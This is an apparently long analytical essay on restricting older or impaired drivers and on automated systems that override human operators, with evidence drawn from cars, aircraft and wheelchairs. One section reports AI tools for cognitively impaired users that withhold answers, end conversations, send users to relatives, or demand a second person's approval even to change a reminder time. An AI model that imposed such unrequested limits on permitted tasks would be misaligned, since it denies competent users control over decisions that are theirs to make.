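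The benefit of restrictions to drivers is easier to see than the benefit to safety. A Californian researcher interviewed 65 people whom the licensing agency had recently re-examined. Of the 30 who had lost their licences, 83% had difficulty getting to the grocery store and half were "very angry" with the agency. Of the ten with new restrictions, one had difficulty reaching a doctor or hospital and none was very angry. The groups are small, some of the restrictions only required glasses, and the people who lost their licences were probably already in worse health. Still, health alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference in getting to the shops.

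Researchers in Ottawa asked 86 older drivers to weigh 11 restrictions against the risk of losing their licences altogether. The drivers most readily accepted regular assessments, adaptations to the car and daylight-only driving. They were less willing to drive only to certain destinations, stay within 10 kilometres of home, avoid faster roads or always take another licensed driver. Drivers seem to accept most easily the restrictions that change their lives least, but these may also prevent few crashes.

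### Self-imposed limits and retraining

Many drivers restrict themselves before anyone tells them to. In an Iowa survey of 522 drivers aged 70 and over, those who later received a restriction were already driving fewer miles than other drivers, and less often at night or on fast roads. A self-imposed limit leaves the person in charge and can change from day to day, so a woman whose eyes are tired can postpone a trip until morning. But self-restriction works only if drivers recognise their own weaknesses. A man who doesn't realise that a stroke makes him miss things on his left has no reason to avoid busy junctions.

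Retraining might help people drive better and judge their own driving more accurately. *Effects of a Proactive Driving Transition Class on Extending Safe Driving* (Sasaki, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a free monthly class for drivers aged 65 and over in Chitose, Japan. The class combines exercises in attention, vision and spotting hazards with discussion of how participants will live once they stop driving. Driving instructors also take participants on the road and point out their mistakes.

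Among 29 participants, average scores on a standard road test rose over a year. The gain was about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, which researchers usually count as large. The study had no comparison group, and participants drove the same route both times, so practice may explain some of the gain. Another 46 people took a road test but did not complete two tests a year apart, and those who did may have been the most motivated.

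In a separate questionnaire, 48 of 71 participants felt more confident about continuing to drive, and 40 had started to think about when to give up their licences. Extra confidence is useful only if their driving has improved. The second result may matter more, because few people make plans to stop driving.

### Helping people who have to stop

The best evidence on helping people after they stop driving comes from a randomised trial of UQDRIVE, an Australian programme, reported in *Effect of a group intervention to promote older adults' adjustment* (Liddle, Haynes and colleagues, 2014). The researchers paired people by age, sex and self-rated health, then randomly chose one of each pair for the programme, according to the trial's registration, *Evaluation of a group intervention to promote older people's adjustment* (ANZCTR, 2007). They analysed results for 131 people aged 60 or over who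 had stopped driving or planned to stop within a year, of whom 67 took the programme and 64 were on a waiting list.

The groups met weekly for six weeks, for three to four hours each time. Participants discussed loss and adjustment, heard guest speakers, practised using transport information services and went on outings without a car. They also checked the safety of local walking routes, which is useful because older people face danger on foot.

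Immediately after the programme, participants left home an average of 5.9 times a week, compared with 4.4 in the other group. They also walked and used public transport more. Three months later, the difference in outings was no longer clear, though participants were still more satisfied with their transport. Many people had dropped out by then, so the trial doesn't show whether the benefit fades. The researchers also planned to measure depression and anxiety, but the abstract gives no results for either. The programme excluded people with cognitive impairment, the people a dementia detector would stop from driving.

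A Canadian study that included people with dementia compared a support group about giving up driving with an ordinary dementia support group, and found fewer depressive symptoms in the driving group. According to ARIIA's *Ceasing to drive*, an Australian summary of the evidence, 47 people took part, and 74% of those in the driving group said it had helped them cope. ARIIA describes the allocation as random, but *A Systematic Review of Effective Interventions and Strategies to Support the Transition* (Dickerson, Stapleton and colleagues, 2024) classifies the study as non-randomised. If the review is right, the groups may have differed from the start.

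Dickerson and colleagues found only one other controlled study, an American trial of a course for relatives of people with cognitive impairment. A review seven years earlier, in 2017, had found the same three studies. All three had small samples or high dropout, and the reviewers rated their quality as low. The results are encouraging but too weak to show that a programme could make up for most of what people lose.

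Providing transport does not seem to be enough either, judging by the Baltimore and LongROAD studies of former drivers. One reason may be lack of practice. Dickerson and colleagues cite a survey of older people in seven countries in which between 60% and 93% said they never used other forms of transport such as buses, trains or taxis. A free bus pass does little for someone who has not caught a bus for forty years and is afraid of missing his stop. UQDRIVE's outings give participants practice, which may be why they travelled more.

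### Agreeing in advance who may say stop

A driver can make an advance agreement while still well, naming who may tell him to stop driving and on what grounds. A 72-year-old woman might write that her son may take her keys if she fails a road test, or if her doctor and sister both think she is unsafe to drive. Grounds that other people can check, such as a failed test, leave less room for argument than a phrase like "when I am no longer safe".

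In a survey of 874 older Americans, three-quarters found it hard to believe that they would ever stop driving, and only 8% had planned for it. The reviewers recommend that doctors raise the subject before there is a problem and return to it regularly, so that the driver feels the eventual decision is partly their own.

There is little evidence on the agreements. At the Crossroads, the American course for relatives, teaches them how to make an agreement, among other skills. Relatives who attended were more aware of agreements than those who received only written materials. But none of the results Dickerson and colleagues list shows whether anyone signed an agreement or stopped driving sooner because of one.

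An agreement is most needed when the driver no longer wants to keep it. Suppose the woman fails her road test at 80 and insists she never meant what she wrote. If she still has decision-making capacity, she can change her mind about risks to herself, just as a patient with capacity can withdraw earlier instructions. If she has lost capacity, the agreement is good evidence of what she valued when she could think it through. But on Jaworska's view, her present wishes should count for more than the agreement, and she may care about driving more than almost anything else.

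The danger to other people makes this conflict less important than it is in medicine. If the woman is dangerous enough, the harm principle justifies stopping her whatever she wrote, and if she is safe, the agreement should not be used to take away her car. The agreement is mainly useful for settling in advance who will speak to her and what evidence they need. That could spare her son from choosing the moment himself, and she may find it easier to hear the news from someone she picked. A relative can still misuse an agreement, for example by demanding repeated tests until she fails one.

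### Can partial automation keep an impaired person driving?

A car might also do the parts of driving that a person no longer does well. In *Semi-Autonomous Vehicles as a Cognitive Assistive Device for Older Adults* (2019), Knoefel, Wallace and colleagues compare such automation to a hearing aid or a walking frame. They imagine licences that require the car to have certain automatic features, as some already require the driver to wear glasses. For instance, a driver who drifts out of her lane might need a car that first shakes the steering wheel and then corrects the steering.

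In that example the car backs up the driver, much as some powered wheelchairs keep their users from hitting things. With more automation, the driver has to supervise the car instead. Under conditional automation, the car drives itself in some conditions but asks the person to take over when it reaches its limits. The person then has to work out quickly what is happening, often in a complicated situation. This is especially hard for people with cognitive impairment, who often think more slowly and have trouble switching attention.

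*Dynamics of Affective States During Takeover Requests in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Hajian, Abedi and colleagues, 2025) examines how older people react to these requests. In a simulator in Toronto, 18 healthy people and five with mild cognitive impairment or very mild dementia rode in a car that drove itself and sometimes prompted them to take control. The requests came on straight and curved roads, at 50 or 100 kilometres an hour. Software used video of their faces to estimate how pleasant and how intense their emotions were.

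Healthy participants looked slightly more alert when a request came on a curve or at high speed. Those with cognitive impairment looked less alert on the slow curve, and their expressions became more positive. Their alertness hardly changed on the fast curve, which was the most demanding. The researchers suggest that these participants may not have recognised how demanding the situation was.

This is weak evidence about whether they could drive safely. The published results cover facial expressions, not how quickly or how well anyone took back control. Dementia can also make a face less expressive, and researchers often train such software on younger people's faces.

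The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The researchers report that chance alone would produce most of the changes less than once in 1,000 times, but their test cannot give a result that strong with only five people. Even if all five changed in the same direction, chance would produce a result that one-sided about 6% of the time (2 of 32 possible patterns). The researchers must have counted repeated measurements of the same faces as separate evidence, since the software produced 16 measurements every second.

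Even so, the design of these cars is a reason for caution regardless of this experiment, because a car that relies on an impaired person as its backup may fail when that person most needs to take over. Automatic braking or steering correction avoids this problem because the machine is the backup, but it cannot make up for a driver who takes the wrong exit or no longer recognises a red light.

A passenger in a driverless taxi never has operational control, so no handover is needed. The taxi would replace many of the trips a former driver loses. But the passenger still has to order the taxi, find it and recognise the destination, so someone with dementia might need as much help with it as with a bus.

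### Protective limits in AI tools

People with cognitive impairment already use AI systems that limit what they can do. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 45 people with mild, moderate or severe impairment who used tools such as medical question-answering assistants, health apps and conversational companions. Some tools declined to give a diagnosis, ended long conversations or told users to ask a relative before acting. One app had a strict safeguard on even a very small change, requiring a second person's face when a man with mild impairment tried to change the time of a reminder.

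Almost all the people with mild impairment objected to some of these limits. A 67-year-old man trusted an assistant more because it told him to see a doctor instead of guessing why he was dizzy. But he resented a system telling him to consult his family about things he could decide himself, and replied, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." A woman complained that the protective steps had become a barrier because they complicated tasks she could previously do alone.

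Bad advice about diet or medicine mainly endangers the user, so the harm principle gives these limits little support. Soft paternalism could justify them, but only for someone who cannot understand the advice.

Some users welcomed the limits. A 69-year-old man with moderate impairment said he would once have been angry about them, but could now feel his mind slowing down. "This kind of limited information is just right for me," he said. Many people with more severe impairment seemed not to mind either, but the researchers did not interview anyone with severe impairment. They relied on relatives and doctors, one of whom said a woman "just does whatever she's told".

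Meng and colleagues warn against treating such silence as approval, because people may have adapted to the limits or may no longer be able to recognise or describe what bothers them. The researchers recommend listening to people while their impairment is mild and they can still object. That is sensible, but early objections may not last, as the man who came to welcome the limits shows. If he had written an advance agreement when he was well, he might have refused the protection he later wanted.

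## What have machines that override their operators done in practice?

Automatic emergency braking is the most widespread system that overrides its operator, and its record is the best measured. The car brakes only when a collision is close and the driver has done too little to avoid it, for example because they were glancing at a phone, and it returns control within seconds. In many cars the driver can cancel the braking by steering away or pressing the accelerator.

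Detailed figures come from PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), a study by a partnership of carmakers and NHTSA. The researchers matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police crash reports from 16 states. A plain count of crashes would mislead, because people who buy newer, better-equipped cars may drive more, or more carefully. The researchers therefore compared two kinds of crash. Emergency braking should reduce how often a car runs into the one in front, but not how often another driver runs into it from behind, so the second kind shows how exposed the car was to traffic:

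effectiveness = 1 − (S₁ / C₁) / (S₀ / C₀)

One way to estimate the effect of automatic braking is to compare how often cars with and without it strike the car ahead, relative to how often they are struck. If equipped cars strike another car 50 times for every 100 times they are struck, and unequipped cars do so 98 times, the ratio is 0.50/0.98, or 0.51, which means a 49% reduction in crashes in which the car strikes the one ahead.

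The study found the same, with crashes falling by 49.1% (95% interval 48.5 to 49.7). Crashes with at least a moderate injury fell by 55.3%, and those with a fatal or serious injury by 41.8%. The systems have improved, reducing crashes by 45.5% in 2015 to 2017 models and by 51.6% in 2021 to 2023 models. They were less effective in the dark. Their effect on injury crashes was also smaller on wet roads, on bends and when someone over 65 was in the car.

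These figures are convincing, but they do not measure the effect of automatic braking alone. Every car that had it also had a collision warning, so some of the benefit comes from drivers who braked for themselves. The records also show only that a car had the system, not that the driver had left it on, which probably makes the system look less effective than it is. However, if cars that brake suddenly are hit from behind more often, C₁ rises and the formula counts that harm as extra effectiveness.

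Pedestrians and cyclists benefit much less. Cars with a version of the system that also detects people had 8.5% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists (95% interval 3.6 to 13.2). Steering systems also had modest results. Lane departure warnings alone did not clearly reduce crashes where a car runs off the road. When the car could also steer itself back, with the driver still free to turn the wheel, these crashes fell by 5.3%, and those with at least a moderate injury fell by 9.2%.

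### Braking for nothing

False activations are harder to count because there is no police report when a car brakes for a shadow and nothing hits it. NHTSA once investigated about 250,000 trucks after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road, according to Land Line's *NHTSA unveils automatic emergency braking proposal for light vehicles*. Some of the trucks had stopped completely in the travel lane, but the agency reported no crashes. Most drivers who have a scare but no crash never write to a regulator, so there were probably more incidents than complaints.

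NHTSA's (2024) braking standard includes two tests for false activation and requires the car to alert the driver when the system malfunctions. In the proposed versions of the tests, as JD Supra describes them, a car must not brake for a steel plate like those used to cover trenches in the road, or when it passes between other vehicles. A car could pass both tests and still brake for something else harmless, so the tests set a minimum but do not measure how often false braking happens.

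Carmakers and suppliers argued that the standard would cause more false braking (Automotive News, *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking, automakers say*, 2024). They have an interest in a weaker rule, but the mechanism is plausible. To avoid a crash at a higher speed, a car has to start braking further away, when its sensors have less evidence that the obstacle is real. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, defended the proposed delay to 2031 by saying that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" (Perez, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, 2026). Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, said the delay was unnecessary and endangered road users.

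### Drivers who stop responding or stop watching

Some cars can stop themselves when the driver no longer responds. Mazda and Subaru have such systems, and Volkswagen has sold one called Emergency Assist since the 2010s. When the driver stops steering, braking and accelerating, the car sounds an alarm and jolts the brakes to rouse the driver, then slows to a stop with its hazard lights flashing. The driver can take back control at any point by using the wheel or the pedals.

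The escalation tests whether the driver is really incapacitated. A false alarm only briefly annoys an alert driver, who can respond long before the car stops. But the public evidence for such systems is mainly demonstrations and individual rescues, with nothing comparable to the crash statistics for emergency braking. A car stopped in a motorway lane is also a hazard, so newer designs steer to the roadside.

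Lockouts for inattentive drivers return all of the steering to the person. Tesla's Autosteer keeps the car in its lane while the driver supervises. If the driver ignores repeated prompts to pay attention, the car disables the feature for the rest of the trip, and Tesla can suspend it for longer after several such episodes. A lockout makes sense for someone who has been looking at a phone, but it would be a poor response to someone who is drowsy or ill.

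These lockouts may not work well. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen its warnings and suspensions. After 20 further crashes, NHTSA opened an investigation in April 2024 into whether the remedy was adequate. The signal that triggers the warnings can also be unreliable. When IIHS followed 14 people using Tesla's system over about 12,000 miles, the cars issued 3,858 attention warnings. In about half of those cases, the driver had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the car to detect.

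### The American mandate to detect impaired drivers

The 2021 American law on impaired driving would go much further than any of these systems, because it would let a car block an impaired driver from setting off. It gave NHTSA until November 2024 to write the standard, with a possible extension of up to three years. Cars could comply by measuring blood alcohol or monitoring the driver's performance, but the technology must work passively, so the driver would not have to blow into a tube as with an interlock.

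NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a February report to Congress, gave no date for the standard and described the error rate of current sensors around the legal limit as "unacceptably high". The agency had still not formally proposed a rule by late October, according to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), an opinion column critical of the mandate.

NHTSA's main difficulty is the number of trips. Americans make about 227 billion a year, and the agency warns that even a system with 99.9% accuracy could make "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both sober people it stops and drunk people it misses. An error rate of 0.1% across all 227 billion trips would produce even more, 227 million.

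NHTSA also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020. If a system were right 99.9% of the time about both drunk and sober drivers, it would stop nearly all of those 127 million trips and about 227 million sober ones. Almost two-thirds of the drivers it stopped would be sober, and someone who makes 1,000 trips a year would be wrongly stopped about once a year. Screening older drivers has the same base-rate problem. A sensor might be almost perfect for people who have drunk nothing and err mainly near the legal limit, which would reduce the number of wrongful stops. The agency knows of no technology that is even claimed to come close to 99.9% accuracy.

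The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told the agency that 99.99% would not be acceptable either. By the same arithmetic, such a system would wrongly stop about 23 million trips, and about one in seven of the drivers it stopped would be sober. Whether that is too many depends on how many deaths the system prevents. Crashes involving a driver over the limit killed 12,429 people in 2023. MADD (2026) cites an IIHS estimate that the law would save more than 10,000 lives a year once fully in effect. Preventing that many deaths, about four-fifths of the 2023 total, would require nearly every car to have technology that seldom misses a drunk driver.

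The right response also depends on when the car detects the problem. NHTSA thinks that preventing a parked car from moving is likely to be effective, but that stopping a moving car in its lane "may lead to significant unintended consequences".

Members of Congress have repeatedly attacked the mandate. Thomas Massie, a Republican, argued that the systems could flag safe drivers and disable cars in dangerous conditions, and two colleagues raised concerns about due process, as CBT News reports. In January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 against his amendment to cut off funding, according to the House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026). In June, the House Appropriations Committee approved a similar amendment, under which the government "may study" the technology but gets no money to write the rule. The committee then passed the whole spending bill by 34 votes to 27, according to Bloomberg Government's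 *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026), though a committee vote does not change the law by itself.

Opponents call the technology a "kill switch". MADD replies that the law does not authorise the government to shut down cars remotely, track them or collect drivers' data. That answers the claim about government control, but the law may not stop carmakers from collecting the data themselves.

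The civil liberties groups ACLU, EFF and EPIC address this gap in *Comments on Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024). They do not oppose the mandate as such, and say that careful design could deliver its benefits without invading privacy. They want the system to store as little data as possible, and to keep it for minutes instead of months. They also want hardware that prevents data from leaving the car, since carmakers already send driving data to other companies, and software that outside experts can inspect.

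The groups are more worried about cameras than about alcohol sensors. Recordings of a driver's eye movements can help diagnose depression and neurodegenerative disease, and a camera may also film passengers. A system that compares people with their own past behaviour also has to keep long-term records of them. A car that checked for dementia would probably need both cameras and long-term records, so the groups' objections apply more strongly to it than to a sensor that measures alcohol and does not store the result.

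The groups also expect errors to affect some people more than others. Light-based touch sensors may work less well through dark skin, as some blood-oxygen monitors do, and diabetes can put acetone on the breath, which a breathalyser may register as alcohol. The groups suggest letting drivers voluntarily report wrongful stops to NHTSA, and collecting more detailed data from volunteers. This would work for sober drivers, who know the stop was a mistake, but a driver stopped for suspected dementia might have no way to tell.

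### Aircraft that save their pilots

The US Air Force has a system that takes over only when a pilot is about to fly into the ground. Fighter pilots sometimes crash undamaged aircraft because they pass out when a hard turn drains the blood from their heads, or because they lose track of which way is up. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which entered service on the F-16 in 2014, continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up hard. The pilot can override the system during this manoeuvre and regains control once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

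Its designers required it first to do no harm, then not to impede the pilot, and only then to avoid collisions. It therefore monitors its own data and shuts off if they look faulty, even though the pilot then loses its protection. It also waits until almost the last moment when recovery is possible. A pilot who is flying low on purpose would normally have pulled up by then, so the system rarely interferes with deliberate low flying. The designers accepted that they would lose some aircraft that an earlier or bolder intervention might have saved.

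Pilots had good reason to insist on that order, since their job includes flying close to the ground and they would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity, and his F-16 dived under full power. The system pulled it out of the dive, and he regained consciousness and flew home. By the early 2020s Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credited the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The company has an interest in the count, and someone has to judge whether each pilot would otherwise have crashed, though this is easy to judge when the pilot was unconscious and diving at the ground.

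In some civil aircraft, Garmin's Autoland can take over for the rest of a flight. It can choose an airport, radio air traffic control and land the aircraft without a pilot. A pilot or passenger can start it by pressing a button. It can also start by itself, for example after the aircraft has spent some time in an automatic emergency descent because of low cabin pressure, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. Low pressure can quickly make a crew pass out. A pilot who is able to fly can switch the system off.

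Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, on a Beechcraft King Air flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. King Air Magazine reports that the aircraft dated from 1984 and had received the system that February. The cabin lost pressure soon after take-off, and the operator's chief executive told CBS that Autoland activated on its own. Flying reports that the system landed the aircraft near Denver and nobody was hurt.

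When Garmin Autoland landed a King Air in an emergency, the pilots had put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system engaged (heise online, *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*). According to Aviation A2Z (2025), the operator said that the pilots were conscious and capable throughout, and the American authorities are reviewing the event. Early reports had assumed that the pilots had passed out.

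So the trigger detected the cabin pressure correctly but wrongly indicated that the crew was incapacitated. The mistake did no harm, because the pilots could have cancelled the landing and chose not to. The landing shows that the system can work, but a single case can't show how often it will. About 1,700 aircraft carry the system, according to *Garmin Autoland system* on the aviation site Fliegerfaust, which credits the figure to the trade publication FlightGlobal.

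### How faulty data turned two aircraft against their pilots

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in less than five months. Both began with a sensor that measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and stops producing enough lift.

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, set further forward, which made the nose tend to rise more easily at high angles of attack. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this by tilting the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, so it could not detect when they disagreed.

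On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS responded to this false reading by pushing the nose down for several seconds. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column would have stopped the automatic movement of the tail, but Boeing had disabled that safeguard for MCAS. The captain could still stop it with a switch under his thumb, but MCAS began again five seconds after he released the switch.

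The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the nose went further down each time. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before. They cut power to the motor that moves the tail and completed the flight, so the crash was avoidable. But the pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS, and both crews had to work out what to do amid several other alarms. Congressional investigators later reported that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a similar failure in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.

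By March 2019, Boeing had told airlines how to stop MCAS, the software that automatically pushed the nose down, by cutting power to the motor that moved a surface on the tail. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a sensor failed just after take-off, MCAS pushed the nose down, and the crew cut the power. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the tail surface too hard to move by hand. The crew restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

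Boeing reversed most of these choices when it redesigned MCAS. The system now compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree substantially. It acts once for each high reading instead of repeatedly, and it cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up.

An Airbus A330 had a similar problem even though three separate units supplied data to its flight computers. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board when one of the units began to send brief, wildly wrong values.

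The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that when one unit's angle-of-attack reading differed sharply from the others, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then went back to the live data. This removed single spikes, but on this flight a second spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended. The computers accepted an angle of about 50 degrees as real, which would mean an extreme stall at cruising speed, and commanded the nose down.

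The captain pulled back on his sidestick, but at first the aircraft did not respond. Its hard protection was briefly overriding him, because it was designed on the assumption that a pilot whose inputs conflict with it must be wrong. The aircraft dropped about 650 feet, throwing people against the ceiling. It dived again less than three minutes later. The crew landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia, with 119 people injured, 12 of them seriously.

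The investigators knew of no other such dive in more than 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft, and Airbus has since changed the software. The same protections are meant to stop pilots from stalling an aircraft by mistake, so they could still be well worth having despite one bad event in that many hours. This argument doesn't work for the MAX, which had two fatal crashes in a fleet of fewer than 400 aircraft.

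### Wheelchairs that stop before a collision

Care homes often bar residents with dementia from using powered wheelchairs because the chairs are heavy enough to injure other people. A resident who is too weak to push a manual chair then has to wait for someone to move her. A powered chair that can override her may be the only way for her to have any operational control.

How, Wang and Mihailidis tested a chair of this kind in Toronto in 2013. When a camera detected an obstacle, the chair stopped before hitting it. A recorded voice then suggested which way to steer, and the person could drive around the obstacle. In staged tests with obstacles found in care homes, such as walls, walking frames, canes and people standing or moving, the system responded correctly every time.

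The researchers then asked older people with cognitive impairment to drive an obstacle course with the system and without it. With the system, they had fewer collisions and found driving less demanding, but they did not finish faster. Only two people completed the trial, so although it shows that the idea can work for someone, it can't show how many residents could use such a chair safely.

A wheelchair that sometimes stops by mistake takes a little freedom from a competent user, but it gives a great deal to a resident who would otherwise sit where the staff left her. Knoefel and colleagues hoped for a similar benefit from partly automated cars. However, a wheelchair moves slowly and can stop almost anywhere, whereas a car that stops in traffic creates a new danger.

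### What separates the successes from the failures

| System | What triggers it | How long it acts | Data it relies on | Can the person override it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | An imminent collision ahead | Seconds | Camera, radar or both | Usually, by steering or accelerating |
| Air Force ground avoidance | A predicted path into the ground, at the last moment | Seconds | Navigation data and a terrain map, with checks for faults | Yes |
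| Autoland | A button, or signs such as sustained low cabin pressure | Until the aircraft has landed | Several aircraft systems | Yes |
| MCAS, original version | One high reading | Seconds at a time, repeatedly | One sensor | Yes, but it restarted unless the crew cut the power |
| A330 protection, 2008 | A high angle of attack | Seconds | Three units, with a flaw in how the software compared them | Not at first |

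The successful systems respond to a specific physical hazard, such as an obstacle or a hillside, rather than to a general judgement about the operator. Most act only briefly. Autoland is the exception, but its crew can end the takeover at any time. The best systems also check their data and do nothing when the data are doubtful.

None of these features is enough alone. MCAS had a narrow trigger too, and each push lasted only seconds, but it kept acting on the same false reading. The A330 had three sources of data, which did not help because the software combined them badly. Both aircraft had some means of override, but an override protects people only if a startled person can find it, it works in the conditions where they need it, and the machine does not immediately resume what it was doing.

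Boeing and Airbus also found their faults partly because trained investigators could use flight recorders to establish what each machine had done. A driver whose car wrongly refuses to start has no such evidence unless the car keeps a record that he or someone he trusts can examine. The civil liberties groups want almost nothing stored, which conflicts with this need, but a record that stays in the car and that only the driver can release would partly meet both needs.

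A car that locked out a driver with dementia would have few of the features of the systems that have worked. It would act for months or years on a broad judgement about the person, and letting the driver override it freely would defeat its purpose. The good record of emergency braking is therefore little evidence that such a lock would work well.

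## How can safety gains be weighed against the cost of losing control?

A car that brakes for a distracted driver takes operational control for about two seconds, while one that refuses to start for a driver with dementia may take it for the rest of his life. Either way, someone has to weigh the harm the intervention prevents against the harm it causes, without being certain that the driver is unsafe. The calculation is simplest for braking, and Inagaki and Sheridan worked it out in 2012.

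### A driver who fails to brake

In their example, the car ahead slows sharply and the driver behind has not braked. The computer in his car first classes the traffic as safe or unsafe. If it finds the traffic unsafe, it checks whether the driver is braking. If he does not seem to be, it either sounds a warning or applies the brakes. The calculation uses these symbols:

- U means that the traffic is unsafe, and S that it is safe.
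- A means that the driver is acting (here, braking), and NA that he is taking no action.
- The same letters in quotation marks stand for the computer's conclusions, which may be wrong.
- IA means that the driver initiates the action, in time, after a warning.

A vertical bar means "given that". P("U"|U) is therefore the probability that the computer finds the traffic unsafe when it is unsafe, and P("NA"|NA) is the probability that it notices the driver's inaction when he is doing nothing. P(IA|warning) is the probability that he brakes when he hears the warning. If the computer's two checks fail independently of each other, a warning prevents the accident with probability

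P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)

Automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver's response, so the last factor drops out:

P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

Suppose the three probabilities are 0.95, 0.98 and 0.7. The warning then prevents 65% of these accidents and automatic braking prevents 93%. Better sensors would not make the warning as effective as automatic braking, because even with perfect detection the warning would work only 70% of the time.

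In the model, applying the brakes always prevents the accident. Real brakes sometimes come on too late or on a wet road, which is one reason the measured benefit of emergency braking is closer to half.

The formulas also assume that the driver has already failed to act, so they leave out any effect the system has on how often drivers fail to act. Japanese regulators worried that drivers would stop paying attention, and at first they allowed automatic braking only to soften a collision, not to avoid one. Inagaki doubts that many drivers would become less attentive because they rely on emergency braking. It acts for only a few seconds, so the driver gains no time for anything else, and few drivers ever see it work.

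Warnings may be more likely to make drivers dependent. *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support* (Itoh, 2008) describes an experiment in which some drivers who received early alarms began braking when they heard the alarm instead of when they saw danger. They braked much later when the alarm failed to sound.

### When danger is rare

The computer also intervenes by mistake. When the traffic is safe and the driver is, quite properly, not braking, the probability of a false intervention is

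P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA)

When danger is rare, most warnings or automatic braking can be unnecessary even if the system is accurate. Suppose a computer checks the traffic at 100,000 moments when the driver is not braking, and only ten are dangerous. If it recognizes nine of those ten and misreads one safe moment in 1,000, it will intervene correctly nine times and wrongly about 100 times. More than 90% of its interventions will be false, although it is right about safe traffic 99.9% of the time.

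A wrong action does more harm than a wrong warning, mainly because another car may hit one that brakes for no reason. In this example, automatic braking prevents 9.3 accidents and warnings prevent 6.5, a difference of 2.8. Automatic braking is therefore the better choice only if an accident does at least 35 times the extra harm that a false braking does compared with a false warning (98 divided by 2.8). That is likely if false braking only jolts people. But if one in 35 false brakings caused an equally bad rear-end collision, automatic braking would have no advantage.

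False warnings also reduce the safety benefit if they erode drivers' trust. If that loss of trust lowered P(IA|warning) from 0.7 to 0.4, the warning would prevent only 37% of accidents.

The computer could make fewer mistakes by waiting for more information before it decides. Waiting suits automatic braking better than a warning, because a late warning leaves the driver too little time to respond. The Air Force's ground-avoidance system waits until almost the last moment for a similar reason.

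### Blocking a lane change

In Inagaki and Sheridan's other case, a driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car behind him. Here the computer makes its checks in the opposite order from the first case. It first infers that he intends to change lanes, for example because he looks in the side mirror more often, and then checks whether the next lane is clear.

Here A means that the driver is about to change lanes, and BO that he breaks off the manoeuvre. The probability of preventing an accident is

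- with a warning, P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|warning)
- with soft protection, P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|soft protection)
- with hard protection, P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)

Hard protection performs best because the last factor is again absent. The chance of wrongly intervening in a safe lane change is P("A"|A) × P("U"|S) under all three, but only hard protection prevents the driver from completing the lane change.

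Such mistakes are hard to eliminate. Engineers tend to prefer false alarms to missed dangers, and no single setting matches both a skilled driver's and a nervous driver's idea of what is unsafe. The computer may also wrongly infer that a driver wants to change lanes. A warning would annoy him, but he probably wouldn't notice protection that came on silently, because he would feel it only if he turned the wheel.

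### Which interventions do drivers accept?

Inagaki and Itoh (2006), in *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring*, tested both cases on ten students aged 21 to 24 in a moving simulator. The students drove at about 80 km/h while doing sums aloud to simulate distraction. In one scenario, their lane was closed ahead and a faster car was in their blind spot. In another, a car cut in front of them and braked hard.

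Automatic braking prevented every collision when the other car cut in, and the students accepted it as readily as a warning. They found the hard steering block less acceptable than a warning, and chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time. The block did not reduce collisions compared with the warning. There were three collisions in 20 trials with the block and one with the warning, too few to tell which was safer. The students drove without help first, so practice may explain part of the improvement under both systems.

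This line of research led Inagaki and Sheridan to conjecture that people accept help with what they have failed to do but resist a prohibition. In *Support by Warning or by Action*, Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007) offer a somewhat different reading, that participants accepted a machine's action as long as it could not surprise them. A steering wheel that suddenly stops working is both a prohibition and a surprise, so the experiments do not show whether people disliked the prohibition or the surprise. The difference matters for revocation because a good explanation in advance can remove the surprise but not the prohibition.

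Later results weaken the conjecture. Itoh and Inagaki (2012) found in *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* that drivers accepted hard protection as readily as a warning or soft protection, and that hard protection prevented more collisions than soft protection did.

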